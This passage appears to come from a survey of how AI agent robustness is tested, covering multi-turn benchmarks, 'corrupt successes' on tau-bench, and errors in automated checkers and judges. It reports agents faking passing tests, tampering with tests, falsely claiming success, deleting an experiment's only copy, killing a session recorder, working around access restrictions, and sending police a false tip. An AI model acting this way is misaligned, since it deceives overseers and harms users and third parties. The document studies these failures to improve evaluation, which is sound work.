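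An agent can also respond to doubt by lowering its confidence while keeping its answer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes that a model's confidence should match its accuracy at every turn. For example, 80% of the answers given at turn 4 with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a useful addition to the two rates but can't replace them, because a model can be well calibrated on average and still change its answers for bad reasons.

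### Instructions and commitments over many turns

Some requirements apply to every reply after a certain point. If a customer asks the agent to write in Portuguese, it should continue to do so until she asks for something else. If the agent tells her that a price is valid until midnight, it should not quote a higher one an hour earlier. The whole-run view handles such cases well, because the tester can write them as invariants:

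always (if an instruction is in force, the reply follows it).

*CAPITU* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions over three turns, on literature tasks in Brazilian Portuguese. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instructions at each turn and the percentage of whole conversations that passed.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
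| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2, lower-scoring setting | 87 | 83 | 84 | 73 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance declined from turn to turn, while GPT-5.2's barely did. But GPT-5.2 failed in more than a quarter of its conversations, so a lack of drift does not show that an agent follows its instructions. Assuming a conversation passes only when all three replies pass, Claude would have passed about 78% of conversations if its failures were independent, but it passed 87%. Its failures therefore seem to cluster in the same conversations.

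The decline can be much steeper. Sabiá-3.1, a model specialised in Portuguese, fell from 97% at the first turn to 70% at the third, and three turns is short for a customer-service conversation. The position of an instruction may matter too. Laban and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so testers should also place instructions in the middle of the conversation.

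### Bounding the risk over many conversations

Even an agent that meets all these requirements most of the time will sometimes fail. The α of the whole-run view can limit how often, once the tester has specified which conversations count. Let U be a rule that gives the probability of each possible next message from the user, given the conversation so far. The requirement for an agent f is then

Pr[a conversation between f and U contains an unacceptable reply] ≤ α.

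For single prompts, U reduces to a fixed distribution. *BEAVER* (2025) defines risk as the probability that a prompt drawn from such a distribution is risky for the model. Using 300 prompts from a privacy test, it concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models. Conversations are harder because the agent's replies influence what the user writes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare harmful outputs, notes that extending its method to conversations would require a model of how the user responds.

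The simplest approach is to sample conversations and count the safe ones. *Lumos* (2025) generates dialogues by a random walk through a graph of prompts and puts a confidence interval on the share that stay safe. It also prints incorrect certification code that Claude wrote for the same task, which shows how easily the statistics can go wrong. One line of that code calculates the range of counts to expect if the true success rate equaled the observed one. If all 50 sampled dialogues were safe, that range would be 50 to 50, which would wrongly imply that failure is impossible. The correct 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true success rate would extend down to about 93%.

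A tester could instead prove a bound for each turn and multiply, as in the p^N formula for steps. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.99, whatever happened before it, the guarantee for 20 turns is about 0.82. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this guarantee by grouping similar points of a conversation into *modes* and treating turns within a mode separately from moves between modes. For example, if 18 of the 20 turns stay within a mode and are each safe with probability at least 0.999, while the other two move between modes and keep the 0.99 bound, the product is about 0.96. The tester must then find the worst path a conversation could take through the modes, so the bound depends on the assumptions about which paths are possible.

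### What a simulated user adds to the uncertainty

In nearly all of these tests, a program plays the user, and its choices affect the result. Laban and colleagues measured part of this effect by varying the simulated user's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, while keeping the assistant's fixed. Lowering the user's temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5 points and GPT-4o's from 41.0 to 35.8. Some of the unreliability that the study attributes to the assistants therefore came from variation in what the simulated user wrote. The sizes are rough, since GPT-4o-mini was even less unreliable with the user's temperature at 0.5.

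Most of the unreliability remained even when both temperatures were 0. At that setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 29.7 points, compared with 2.8 for complete requests. The researchers suggest that a one-word difference early on can change the course of a conversation.

Simulated users also make mistakes. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that fewer than 5% contained errors by the simulator or by the programs that processed the replies. Fewer than 2% contained errors that put the assistant at a disadvantage. Errors this rare can't explain a loss of 39%, but they would make it hard to show that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of conversations.

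The largest uncertainty is whether real users behave like the simulated one. Suppose that at each turn the two would write the same message with a probability of at least 1 − η, given the same conversation so far. A real and a simulated conversation can then be paired so that they stay identical for T turns with a probability of at least (1 − η)^T. The true risk may therefore differ from the simulated risk by as much as

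1 − (1 − η)^T.

With η = 0.01 and T = 20, the formula gives a worst-case error of about 18 percentage points, though the actual error may be far smaller. Sampling 10,000 conversations would reduce the statistical error to less than one point either way, but it would not change the worst-case figure. A confidence interval calculated from simulated conversations accounts only for the statistical error.

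The direction of the error is also uncertain. Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem, because their simulated user always supplies all the information and never gives up in frustration. But real users can be more helpful than the simulated one. A customer who sees the agent assume the wrong fare may object at once, while the simulated user's task was only to reveal the next shard.

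### Which goals can become outcomes

Some conversational goals have outcomes that a tester can check, even without a database. The four examples below are requests the airline's agent might receive.

| What the customer wants | What a tester can check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| A decision on her refund | The final answer, against the fare rules | A wrong answer she acted on earlier |
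| An explanation of the rules | Whether she can apply them to a new case | What she already knew |
| Help choosing between two trips | Whether the chosen trip meets her stated needs | Needs she discovers on the way |
| Comfort after a bereavement | Whether the agent made false promises or pressed her to buy | Whether it comforted her |

The refund question is the easiest to turn into a checkable task, because the rules and the customer's circumstances settle the answer. The tests by Laban and colleagues also use tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show whether models get lost in creative work too. An explanation is harder to check because its outcome is a change in the customer's understanding. Asking her to apply the rule afterwards works with a real person, but a language model playing the customer may have known the rule from the start.

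When a customer is choosing between trips, the conversation can change her goal. She may begin by wanting the cheapest trip and realise, after a question from the agent, that she cares more about arriving before dark. Judging her final choice against her first message would penalise a useful conversation. The tester can instead compare the choice with her last stated preferences, provided the agent didn't talk her into them.

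A conversation meant to comfort someone has no correct final answer to check. A satisfaction rating is a risky substitute because an agent that gives in to every objection may earn a high one. The tester can instead set limits that apply throughout the conversation, such as never promising a bereavement refund that the airline doesn't offer. Checking those limits can catch a harmful conversation, but a person still has to judge whether the conversation helped.

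## How often a correct end state hides an unacceptable run

When an agent changes a booking, the tester can check the database for a definite result, but Run C passes that check even though the agent skipped both verification and confirmation. If such runs are rare, checking the end state is an adequate substitute for reading the whole trajectory and takes less work. Three studies from 2026 looked for such runs.

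### Successes that broke a rule

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way. The researchers tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Each model attempted every task four times with a simulated customer. They kept the benchmark's own measure of success and added four checks of what they call procedural integrity.

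| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the company's rules | Changing a flight without the customer's agreement |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the rules with the rules themselves | Inventing a fee for cancellations |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did with what it did | Reporting a bag that it never added |
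| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reports with what the tools returned | Quoting $40 when the tool returned $45 |

Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered her direct questions. A success counts as clean only if the run passes all six:

clean success = success × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅ × c₆,

where every factor is 0 or 1. The table shows how much of each model's performance survived.

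| Model and tasks | Success rate | Clean success rate | Share of successes with a violation | pass^4 | Clean pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
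| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes therefore contained a violation. On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on the benchmark's measure but lower once violations count against a run, so a shop that chose between them by end states would pick the model that breaks more rules. On the airline tasks, Kimi scores higher on both measures.

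GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks falls by about a quarter, but its pass^4 falls by more than half. If the violations had always occurred on the same tasks, the two figures would have fallen by roughly similar proportions. GPT-5 completed 87% of the retail tasks cleanly in at least one of its four attempts, but only 24% in all four. It could follow the rules on most tasks but did not do so reliably, so one clean run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

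GPT-5 also judged the runs for violations, including its own, using the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that it marked as corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Some of the false alarms were harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". Because the researchers reviewed only the flagged runs, their check can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed or whether it was lenient with its own runs.

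### What counts as a violation

The 27–78% range depends on treating every violation as equally serious, so a misquoted policy disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does. In the airline runs, misstatements of policy or data made up 65% of Kimi's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 35% of GPT-5's. Mistral miscalculated refunds and made up flight details. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to act once the customer had agreed, then never called the tool.

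Counting only forbidden actions gives a lower figure. On the retail tasks, 91% of GPT-5's runs passed the check on actions, so at most 9% took a forbidden action. If all of those runs ended successfully, they would make up about 11% of the successful ones. That would still be a lot for a service desk that handles payments. A wrong statement can also do harm, for example if a customer cancels her trip because of it. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their operational risk, which would separate the two kinds of violation better than a single yes or no.

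Flaws in the benchmark contributed to some of the corrupt successes. The simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. If the task called for an unchanged database, the run counted as a success by accident. The end-state check could also reject correct runs. In some tasks, the designers had overlooked a legitimate solution, and the database comparison failed agents that chose it.

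### Building a test for each rule

Cao and colleagues could find only the violations that occurred during the benchmark's tasks. *AGENTEST* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the rules and constructs situations in which each one matters. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions, and adds others that a business of that kind would expect. It then splits each rule into scenarios and writes them in the *Given–When–Then* format, which software developers use to describe behaviour.

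In τ²-bench's airline, for example, a customer may cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled the flight, if she has a business-class booking, or if her insurance covers the reason. This rule produces four scenarios in which the agent may cancel and two in which it must not. One of the latter reads roughly as follows:

- Given: she booked three days ago in economy, the flight is still operating, and she has no insurance.
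- When: she asks to cancel.
- Then: the agent must not cancel the booking.

For each specification, the program finds a booking that satisfies the "Given" part, or alters one until it does. It gives a simulated customer the request and the facts she would know, lets her talk to the agent, and records the run. Code checks anything with a definite form, such as who owns a booking or which tool call came first. A language model judges the rest, such as whether the customer agreed to a charge. It must support its answer with quotations, which the program looks up in the record. The program sets all the checks before the run starts, and they cover the agent's messages, its tool calls and the changes to the database.

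Each specification had three test runs. In the first, the customer was straightforward. In the other two, she followed one of 67 strategies that might lead the agent to break the rule. For example, she could agree to a change before the agent had listed the details, or narrowly fail to meet a condition.

Quan and colleagues obtained 551 specifications for τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom agents and could test 504 of them. Agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash violated 89 specifications, and agents running Qwen-3.8-Flash violated 121. About one in eight of the 551 was wrong. For example, one banned post-office boxes, which no source supported. But the researchers reviewed every run by hand and counted only the violations they could confirm.

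The most common fault was a tool call with an invalid or invented value. In Run C, the fault was acting before a required check or confirmation, which accounted for 12 of the violated specifications with DeepSeek and 25 with Qwen. In each of these cases, the rule was in the agent's instructions or tool definitions.

These counts are incomplete. Three existing testing methods together found 20 more violations with DeepSeek and 25 more with Qwen, mostly in conversations where the customer wanted several things at once. A program that tests one rule at a time does not create such conversations.

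### What even an ideal database check would miss

For each run with a confirmed violation, Quan and colleagues asked whether a run that followed the rules could have left the database in the same state. If so, even a perfect check of the final database would have missed the violation. This was true of 60% of the violating runs with DeepSeek and 59% of those with Qwen. The agent left the database unchanged in 42% of the violating runs with DeepSeek and 37% of those with Qwen. In another 18% and 22%, it changed the database, but a run that followed the rules could have produced the same result.

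Such a violation can be serious. In one of their cases, Alice asks the airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The booking is valid, and the database looks as it would if Bob had made the request himself.

The agent's instructions required it to identify the user, and the baggage tool accepted any reservation number. Neither required the user to own the reservation. The researchers found 9 violated specifications of this type with DeepSeek and 10 with Qwen. For each model, all but one concerned an unwritten rule. None of the three existing methods found any, because finding them requires a tester to think of giving one customer another's reservation number.

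This is also a problem for the whole-run view, because a tester who enforced only the airline's written rules would have passed Alice's run too. Such unstated rules accounted for 45 of the 89 violated specifications with DeepSeek and 44 of the 121 with Qwen. Quan and colleagues treat these cases as defects of the agent as a whole, including its instructions and tools. That seems right for judging robustness, since Bob pays for the bag whichever part was at fault, though it may seem unfair to blame an agent for breaking a rule it never received.

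### Straightforward customers and difficult ones

In the straightforward first round with DeepSeek, the agents broke the rule under test in 6 of 504 runs (1.2%). In the two rounds with strategies, they broke it in about 110 of 1,008 runs (11%). This comparison is close to a test of robustness because the rule and the basic request stay the same while the customer's behaviour, and sometimes a detail of the data, changes. The rate of violations rose about ninefold, but most violations left no trace in the database, so an accuracy ratio calculated from end states would miss most of the deterioration.

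Neither study shows how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Quan and colleagues chose strategies that were likely to cause violations, and their program favoured those that had already worked. Cao and colleagues used more ordinary simulated customers, but τ-bench's tasks are a test set, not a sample of what customers ask for. The three models they tested are well behind current models.

Even for straightforward customers, one study reports a violation rate of 1.2%, while the other finds violations in at least 27% of successes. The gap is partly due to how they count. Quan and colleagues count a run only if it breaks the single rule under test, whereas Cao and colleagues count a run if it breaks any rule or contains a false statement.

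Including or omitting a single rule can greatly change the rate of corrupt success, so the rate is hard to interpret without the list of rules behind it. The instructions for all three agents forbid sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. In the first round, agents broke this rule in 69.3% of runs with DeepSeek and 32.2% with Qwen. Quan and colleagues left the rule out of their counts because it would have added the same violation to every method they compared. If they had included it, most of DeepSeek's runs would have counted as unacceptable, although customers would hardly have noticed the violations.

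### Damage that the task's check did not look for

Agents that control a computer can do other kinds of harm. Rahman and colleagues labelled mistakes in 2,518 recorded runs and also audited those runs for unsafe actions. They found 65, most of which were destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

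Some of these actions occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. In another, the agent killed the process that was recording its session.

The audit flagged at most 2.6% of the runs, assuming each unsafe action came from a different run. That figure covers both solved and failed runs, so it is not a rate of corrupt success. It is also approximate, because a keyword search picked out candidate actions and a language model then judged whether each was unsafe, based on the whole trajectory. The two models the researchers tried as judges disagreed more on this question than on any other. The researchers also report that a simple pattern search misses 77% of the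 unsafe actions, so their own keyword search may have missed some too.

In the same trajectories, some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or making it look as if a test had passed. This happened mostly in open-ended scientific work, where no program tested the answer. It is a different problem for the outcome view, because the outcome itself was bad and the agent had made it look good. A better verifier could catch this, for example by repeating the analysis, without looking at the rest of the run.

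### A false tip to the police

In some cases the harm falls on a system that the tester can't inspect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Some models, for instance, found a way to get data that was available only with a token or for a fee, and a check of the data alone would have accepted the result.

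In the best-known case, in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An automated test required the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page about the homicide included a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description. The police said the tip had gone to spam and no one had passed it on for investigation. They also criticised the two months it took to detect and report the incident.

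Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. But the model did what the test asked, by inventing a task for the page and completing it. The effect was in the police's records, which a check of the test's end state would not cover.

A list of forbidden actions would not have caught the tip either. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Either a list of authorised actions or a general rule against sending false statements to people outside the test could have stopped it.

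### Widening the end state

A defender of the outcome view can reply that these checks cover too little. The outcome of a run includes everything it leaves changed, so the verifier should read the customer's payments, the messages the agent sent, the files it had no reason to touch and the system's logs, as well as the booking. This is the view's best reply, and it deals with some of the cases without examining the agent's steps. For other cases, the tester has to add a different kind of information.

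| Case | What the end state must also include | What the tester then judges |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the only copy of an experiment | All files, before and after the run | A loss |
| A mistaken flight change costs a second fee | The customer's payments | A loss |
| An agent invents a cancellation fee | The messages it sent | A false belief it may have left behind |
| Alice adds a bag to Bob's booking | Who requested each change | Permission |
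| An agent verifies identity after changing the flight | The time of each action | Order |
| An agent cancels Tuesday before it has secured Thursday | Every earlier version of the booking | A risk that has passed |

Lost files, extra fees and false beliefs still affect people after a run ends, so a full account of its outcome should include them. The timing of an identity check is different, because a late check leaves a customer who owns the booking no worse off. A tester who judges that timing is therefore evaluating the whole run, not only its outcome.

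Bob's case is borderline. The charge on his card is a consequence he will notice, but whether it wronged him depends on who asked for the bag. Many booking systems could store the requester's name with the change, and a tester could then count it as part of the end state, even though it describes how the change came about.

In principle, a tester can include a run's full history in its end state. Let H be a log of every message, action, tool result and state in the run. If the end state is the pair (S_f, H), a verifier that reads it can enforce any rule about a single finished run, including the ordering rules and invariants of the whole-run view. The two views therefore differ less in which rules they can express than in which differences between runs can affect the verdict.

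We can test whether a verifier checks the outcome or the path by giving it two runs that leave every person and system in the same condition. A verifier that checks only the outcome must give both runs the same result. Runs A and C are such a pair, because the customer owned the booking and was content with the price. A verifier that passes A and fails C is checking the path, even if it does so by reading a log after the run.

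Widening the end state also removes some of the simplicity that made it attractive. Two good runs will rarely produce identical logs, since times and wording differ, so an exact comparison like τ-bench's no longer works. The tester has to specify what a log may and may not contain, which takes much the same rules as the whole-run view. Even the wider end state leaves out some effects, such as the tip in the police's records.

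A check at the end of the run comes too late to prevent the experiment's deletion, however much of the run it covers. Quan and colleagues point out that many of their checks could run before a tool call takes effect. In the first round, 492 of 579 checks (85%) were fixed rules about tool calls and database states that needed no language model. For example, a baggage tool could refuse any reservation that does not belong to the verified customer, so Alice's request would fail whatever the agent decided. A check that a customer really agreed to a price is harder to build into a tool, because it requires interpreting the conversation.

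## How reliably a run can be judged

Defining robustness by outcome makes the oracle problem (deciding whether a run was correct) manageable for some tasks, because a short program can check the end state. This works if the program can observe everything that matters, the tester can state the goal in advance, and the same starting state can be restored before each run. Otherwise, a person or a judge has to interpret the run. Even when all three conditions hold, checking programs make more mistakes than one would expect from such simple programs.

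| Oracle | What it needs | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the end state | Observable state, fixed goal, resettable environment | Writing a check for each task, then almost nothing per run | Rules broken on the way, effects elsewhere, unforeseen solutions |
| Rule checks over the action log | A complete log and written rules | Writing each rule, then almost nothing per run | Unwritten rules, and anything that depends on what a sentence means |
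| Judge that reads the whole trajectory | The trajectory and a description of acceptable conduct | A model call per run, plus human labels to measure its errors | Many mistakes in long runs, and effects absent from the record |

People can do all of this, but slowly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs of tool-using agents. The reviews took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per run. Suppose a tester wants 59 runs without a failure for each of 12 kinds of disturbance, to show that the failure rate is below 5%. Reviewing them at that pace would take about 127 hours for a single task.

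### Where end-state checks work

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in the other seven the task was broken. One of the broken tasks involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

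The errors were rarest where the three conditions held. WorkArena sets tasks in ServiceNow, a business software system, and its checkers read specific records and fields. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among its 24 failures, although a sample of that size would contain none about one time in twenty even if the true error rate were 12%. Tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, often have several correct end states, and its checkers had rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 failures. AssistantBench uses the live web, which nobody can reset, and 5 of its 23 failures came from broken tasks, such as one where the search engines returned an error or a test to prove the user was human. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many bad runs the same checkers passed.

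In research, the goal can be hard to state in advance. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, had contributors and then reviewers reread the agents' trajectories and output files. They found that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures, errors that only people who knew the physics could have found. When an agent only gives advice, there may be no end state to check, as when the airline's customer asked about a refund. Other effects fall outside the test environment, like the false tip in the police's records.

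### How often checkers are wrong

The experts who reviewed the 496 runs disagreed with the benchmarks' verdicts on 92 of them, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it judges a run | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Compares databases and looks for required text | 112 | 9.8% |
| BFCL v4 | Compares tool calls and simulated state with the expected ones | 200 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | A judge compares the answer with a list of facts | 89 | 13.5% |
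| LiveMCPBench | A judge applies criteria that a model writes anew each time | 95 | 30.5% |

The tasks and agents differed, so the table doesn't rank programs against judges. It does show that programs can give wrong verdicts. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker failed the run because it required "1628", a total that included the cancelled trips. In another task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a person without returning anything. The run passed because the checker required an unchanged database.

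Reviewing runs reveals only the checker errors that happen to arise in them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, instead tested the checkers directly. They altered the correct solution to each task so that they knew whether the resulting run should pass or fail. A run should fail if it does nothing, omits a step or gets an argument slightly wrong, but it should pass if the only change is one extra, harmless lookup.

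Of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, 89 had checkers that judged every version correctly. The checkers for another 33 accepted at least one near miss, and on average they caught only 53% of the near misses for their task. In the remaining 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and on 23 of those an agent that did nothing received full marks. This is a serious weakness for a robustness test, because an agent that gives up when a tool breaks will pass such a task.

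*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found similar problems in the older τ-bench, where 25 of the 50 airline tasks had errors: nine had inconsistent policies, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. The average pass^5 of 13 agents was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% without the flawed ones. The agents must therefore have averaged about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so they almost never passed one five times in a row.

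Corrections can raise or lower scores. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, repairing invalid tasks removed a ceiling on strong models' scores, but fixing a separate scoring flaw showed that the original had scored some models too high.

### Passing a test without doing the task

Agents can also pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. Zhang and colleagues describe a survival-time analysis task whose checker searched the agent's script for five text patterns. It accepted a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers. They also cite an exploit that scored 100% on three programming benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify.

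Training can make this common, because it rewards whatever passes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined shortcuts such as retrieving the original fix for a bug or tampering with the tests. Across three programming benchmarks, agents solved 28.57% of tasks with such shortcuts. After the team filtered out badly specified training tasks and monitored what the agents did, that share fell to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

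Better tests of the final code would catch some of these shortcuts, such as the random survival times, but not a copied fix, which works as well as one the agent wrote itself. The evidence of copying is in the log, which can be checked with a rule.

### What rule checks need

Rule checks are reliable only if they use the right rules and not too many of them. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes checkers automatically, and measured how well its verdicts on τ²-bench agreed with the official ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The full system scored 0.79. Without its library of rules from fields such as airlines and banking, it scored 0.47. With the library but without guidance on how to write checks, such as accepting correct solutions that take an unexpected form, it scored 0.25, writing more checks and rejecting more good runs.

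A single missing rule can cause an error. One automatically written checker rejected a correct booking that included a free bag. When the program that wrote the checker had access to the library, it found a rule linking the baggage allowance to membership, and its new checker accepted the booking.

Sometimes the conversation and the database don't match. In a banking task, Zhang and colleagues removed the tool call that recorded a customer's identity check but left her date of birth in the conversation. A checker that accepted the conversation as evidence passed the altered run, while one that required the database record failed it. They recommend judging runs by the database wherever possible.

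Agents often seem to report work they have not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) classified 36% of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench as "false success", in which the agent ended the conversation as if it had done the task. Some of those agents may have been right, since the benchmark's checker sometimes fails good runs. A judge that sees only the conversation is unlikely to be able to distinguish true claims of success from false ones.

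### Whether judges notice mistakes in long runs

As well as interpreting a conversation, a judge has to notice one bad step among dozens of good ones. Rahman and colleagues used TRAVERSE to test whether six large models could find the first mistake in runs that people had already labelled. The best score for finding the exact step was 26.8% on faulty software runs and 32.3% on faulty computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake also counted, the best scores rose to 48.7% and 54.2%. Science runs were much shorter, and the best judge found the exact step in 63.2% of the faulty ones, though there were only 38.

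A robustness test mainly has to determine whether a run went wrong, and less often where. Rahman and colleagues describe judging whether a run went wrong as far easier, and report F1 scores of up to 88.2% for computer use. F1 combines the share of faulty runs that a judge flags with the share of flagged runs that are faulty. But three-quarters of the computer-use runs were faulty, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 85.7%.

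The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the faulty computer-use runs but also about 80% of the sound ones. On software, it flagged 82% of the faulty runs and about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the faulty software runs and 17% of the sound ones. Neither model is usable as the only oracle for a robustness test.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the large judges. It could also locate them in science runs, which its training did not include. When Scout chose the best of several runs of the same task, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's, a difference of about five tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench it beat the best large model by three tasks out of 500. Most of Scout's training data came from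 terminal tasks, so a tester will probably need labelled runs from the agent's own line of work.

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labelled every step in 1,000 runs (8,509 steps) as helpful, neutral or harmful. After a mistake, any step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects the mistake, and the correction counts as helpful. In Run D, booking Wednesday would be harmful and changing to Thursday would be helpful.

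The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, gave the same label as people on 81.6% of steps. Two human annotators agreed on 89.1%, so the model was not far behind, but labelling every step helpful would have matched people's labels on about 63%. The model agreed with people on the first mistake in 65.8% of runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the TRAVERSE scores, because it includes runs in which both the model and people found no mistake, and because these runs were mostly shorter.

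The strongest models tended to label too many steps correct. Neutral steps were the hardest for them to judge, since the value of a lookup often becomes clear only later. Counting correct steps is a poor way to compare agents. The agent with the lowest success rate had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make further mistakes.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. When Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas judge identical input twice, with random word choice turned off, its verdicts differed on 72 of 500 tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's behavior also varied between runs, so only part of that spread comes from the judge.

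### What checker errors do to a robustness score

A checker with a modest error rate can still measure robustness well, provided that the disturbance doesn't change the error rate. Let s be an agent's true success rate, a the share of good runs that the checker fails, and b the share of bad runs that it passes. The reported success rate is then

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b.

Suppose a disturbance lowers true success from 90% to 80%.

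| Checker | Reported clean | Reported disturbed | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| Fails 6% of good runs and passes 4% of bad ones | 0.850 | 0.760 | 0.894 |
| The same, but passes 20% of bad runs under disturbance | 0.850 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

In the second row, the checker's errors lower both success rates by similar proportions, so they nearly cancel in the ratio. In the third, the reported loss is 6.8% instead of 11.1%, which understates it by almost two-fifths. This could happen if tool faults made the agent give up on tasks that the checker passes even when the agent does nothing.

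The opposite error could also occur if a reworded request led the agent to valid solutions that the checker doesn't recognise. If the checker went from wrongly failing 6% of good runs to 16%, an agent that still succeeded 90% of the time would have a reported rate of 0.760, the same as in the second row, where the agent really did get worse.

Princeton's leaderboard offers some evidence that the errors often cancel. It lists 13 agents for each version of the τ-bench airline tasks. Their median accuracy is 47.2% in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 65.4% on Princeton's page for the corrected tasks, but the median overall robustness score is 0.95 on both. A task that no run can pass adds nothing to either success rate, so it doesn't affect their ratio. For rewording alone, the median rises from 0.89 to 0.93, which may mean that ambiguous tasks make agents look more sensitive to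 wording than they are, though the difference is small for 13 agents. Errors can still distort measures that don't divide one success rate by another. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, scores for safety and predictability improved almost universally on the corrected tasks.

The cancellation also fails for weak agents if the checker passes many bad runs. Suppose the disturbance lowers true success from 30% to 20%, a ratio of 0.667. If the checker fails 6% of good runs and passes 20% of bad ones, with or without the disturbance, the measured ratio would be 0.825.

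Checker errors most affect definitions that set an absolute limit, as the whole-run view does. If a checker fails 6% of good runs at random, a perfect agent has a 2.6% chance of getting through 59 runs without a reported failure, and its measured pass^8 would be about 61%.

### Combining oracles and testing them

Since each oracle misses different things, a tester can use them in sequence. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which programs first check every fact that can be verified from the state. A judge then assesses only what remains, such as whether the agent followed policy or confirmed its actions clearly, and it can't overrule a failed state check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, the benchmark failed a run that the expert accepted.

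So the benchmark failed about 5% of good runs and passed none of the 55 bad ones, which is close to the error rates of the constant-error checker in the example. The researchers wrote the tasks, though, and this design looks more accurate on tasks that suit state checks. The errors were also uneven across agents. The benchmark failed none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 66 good runs but 6 of GPT-4o-mini's 64, so even a checker this accurate can distort a comparison between agents.

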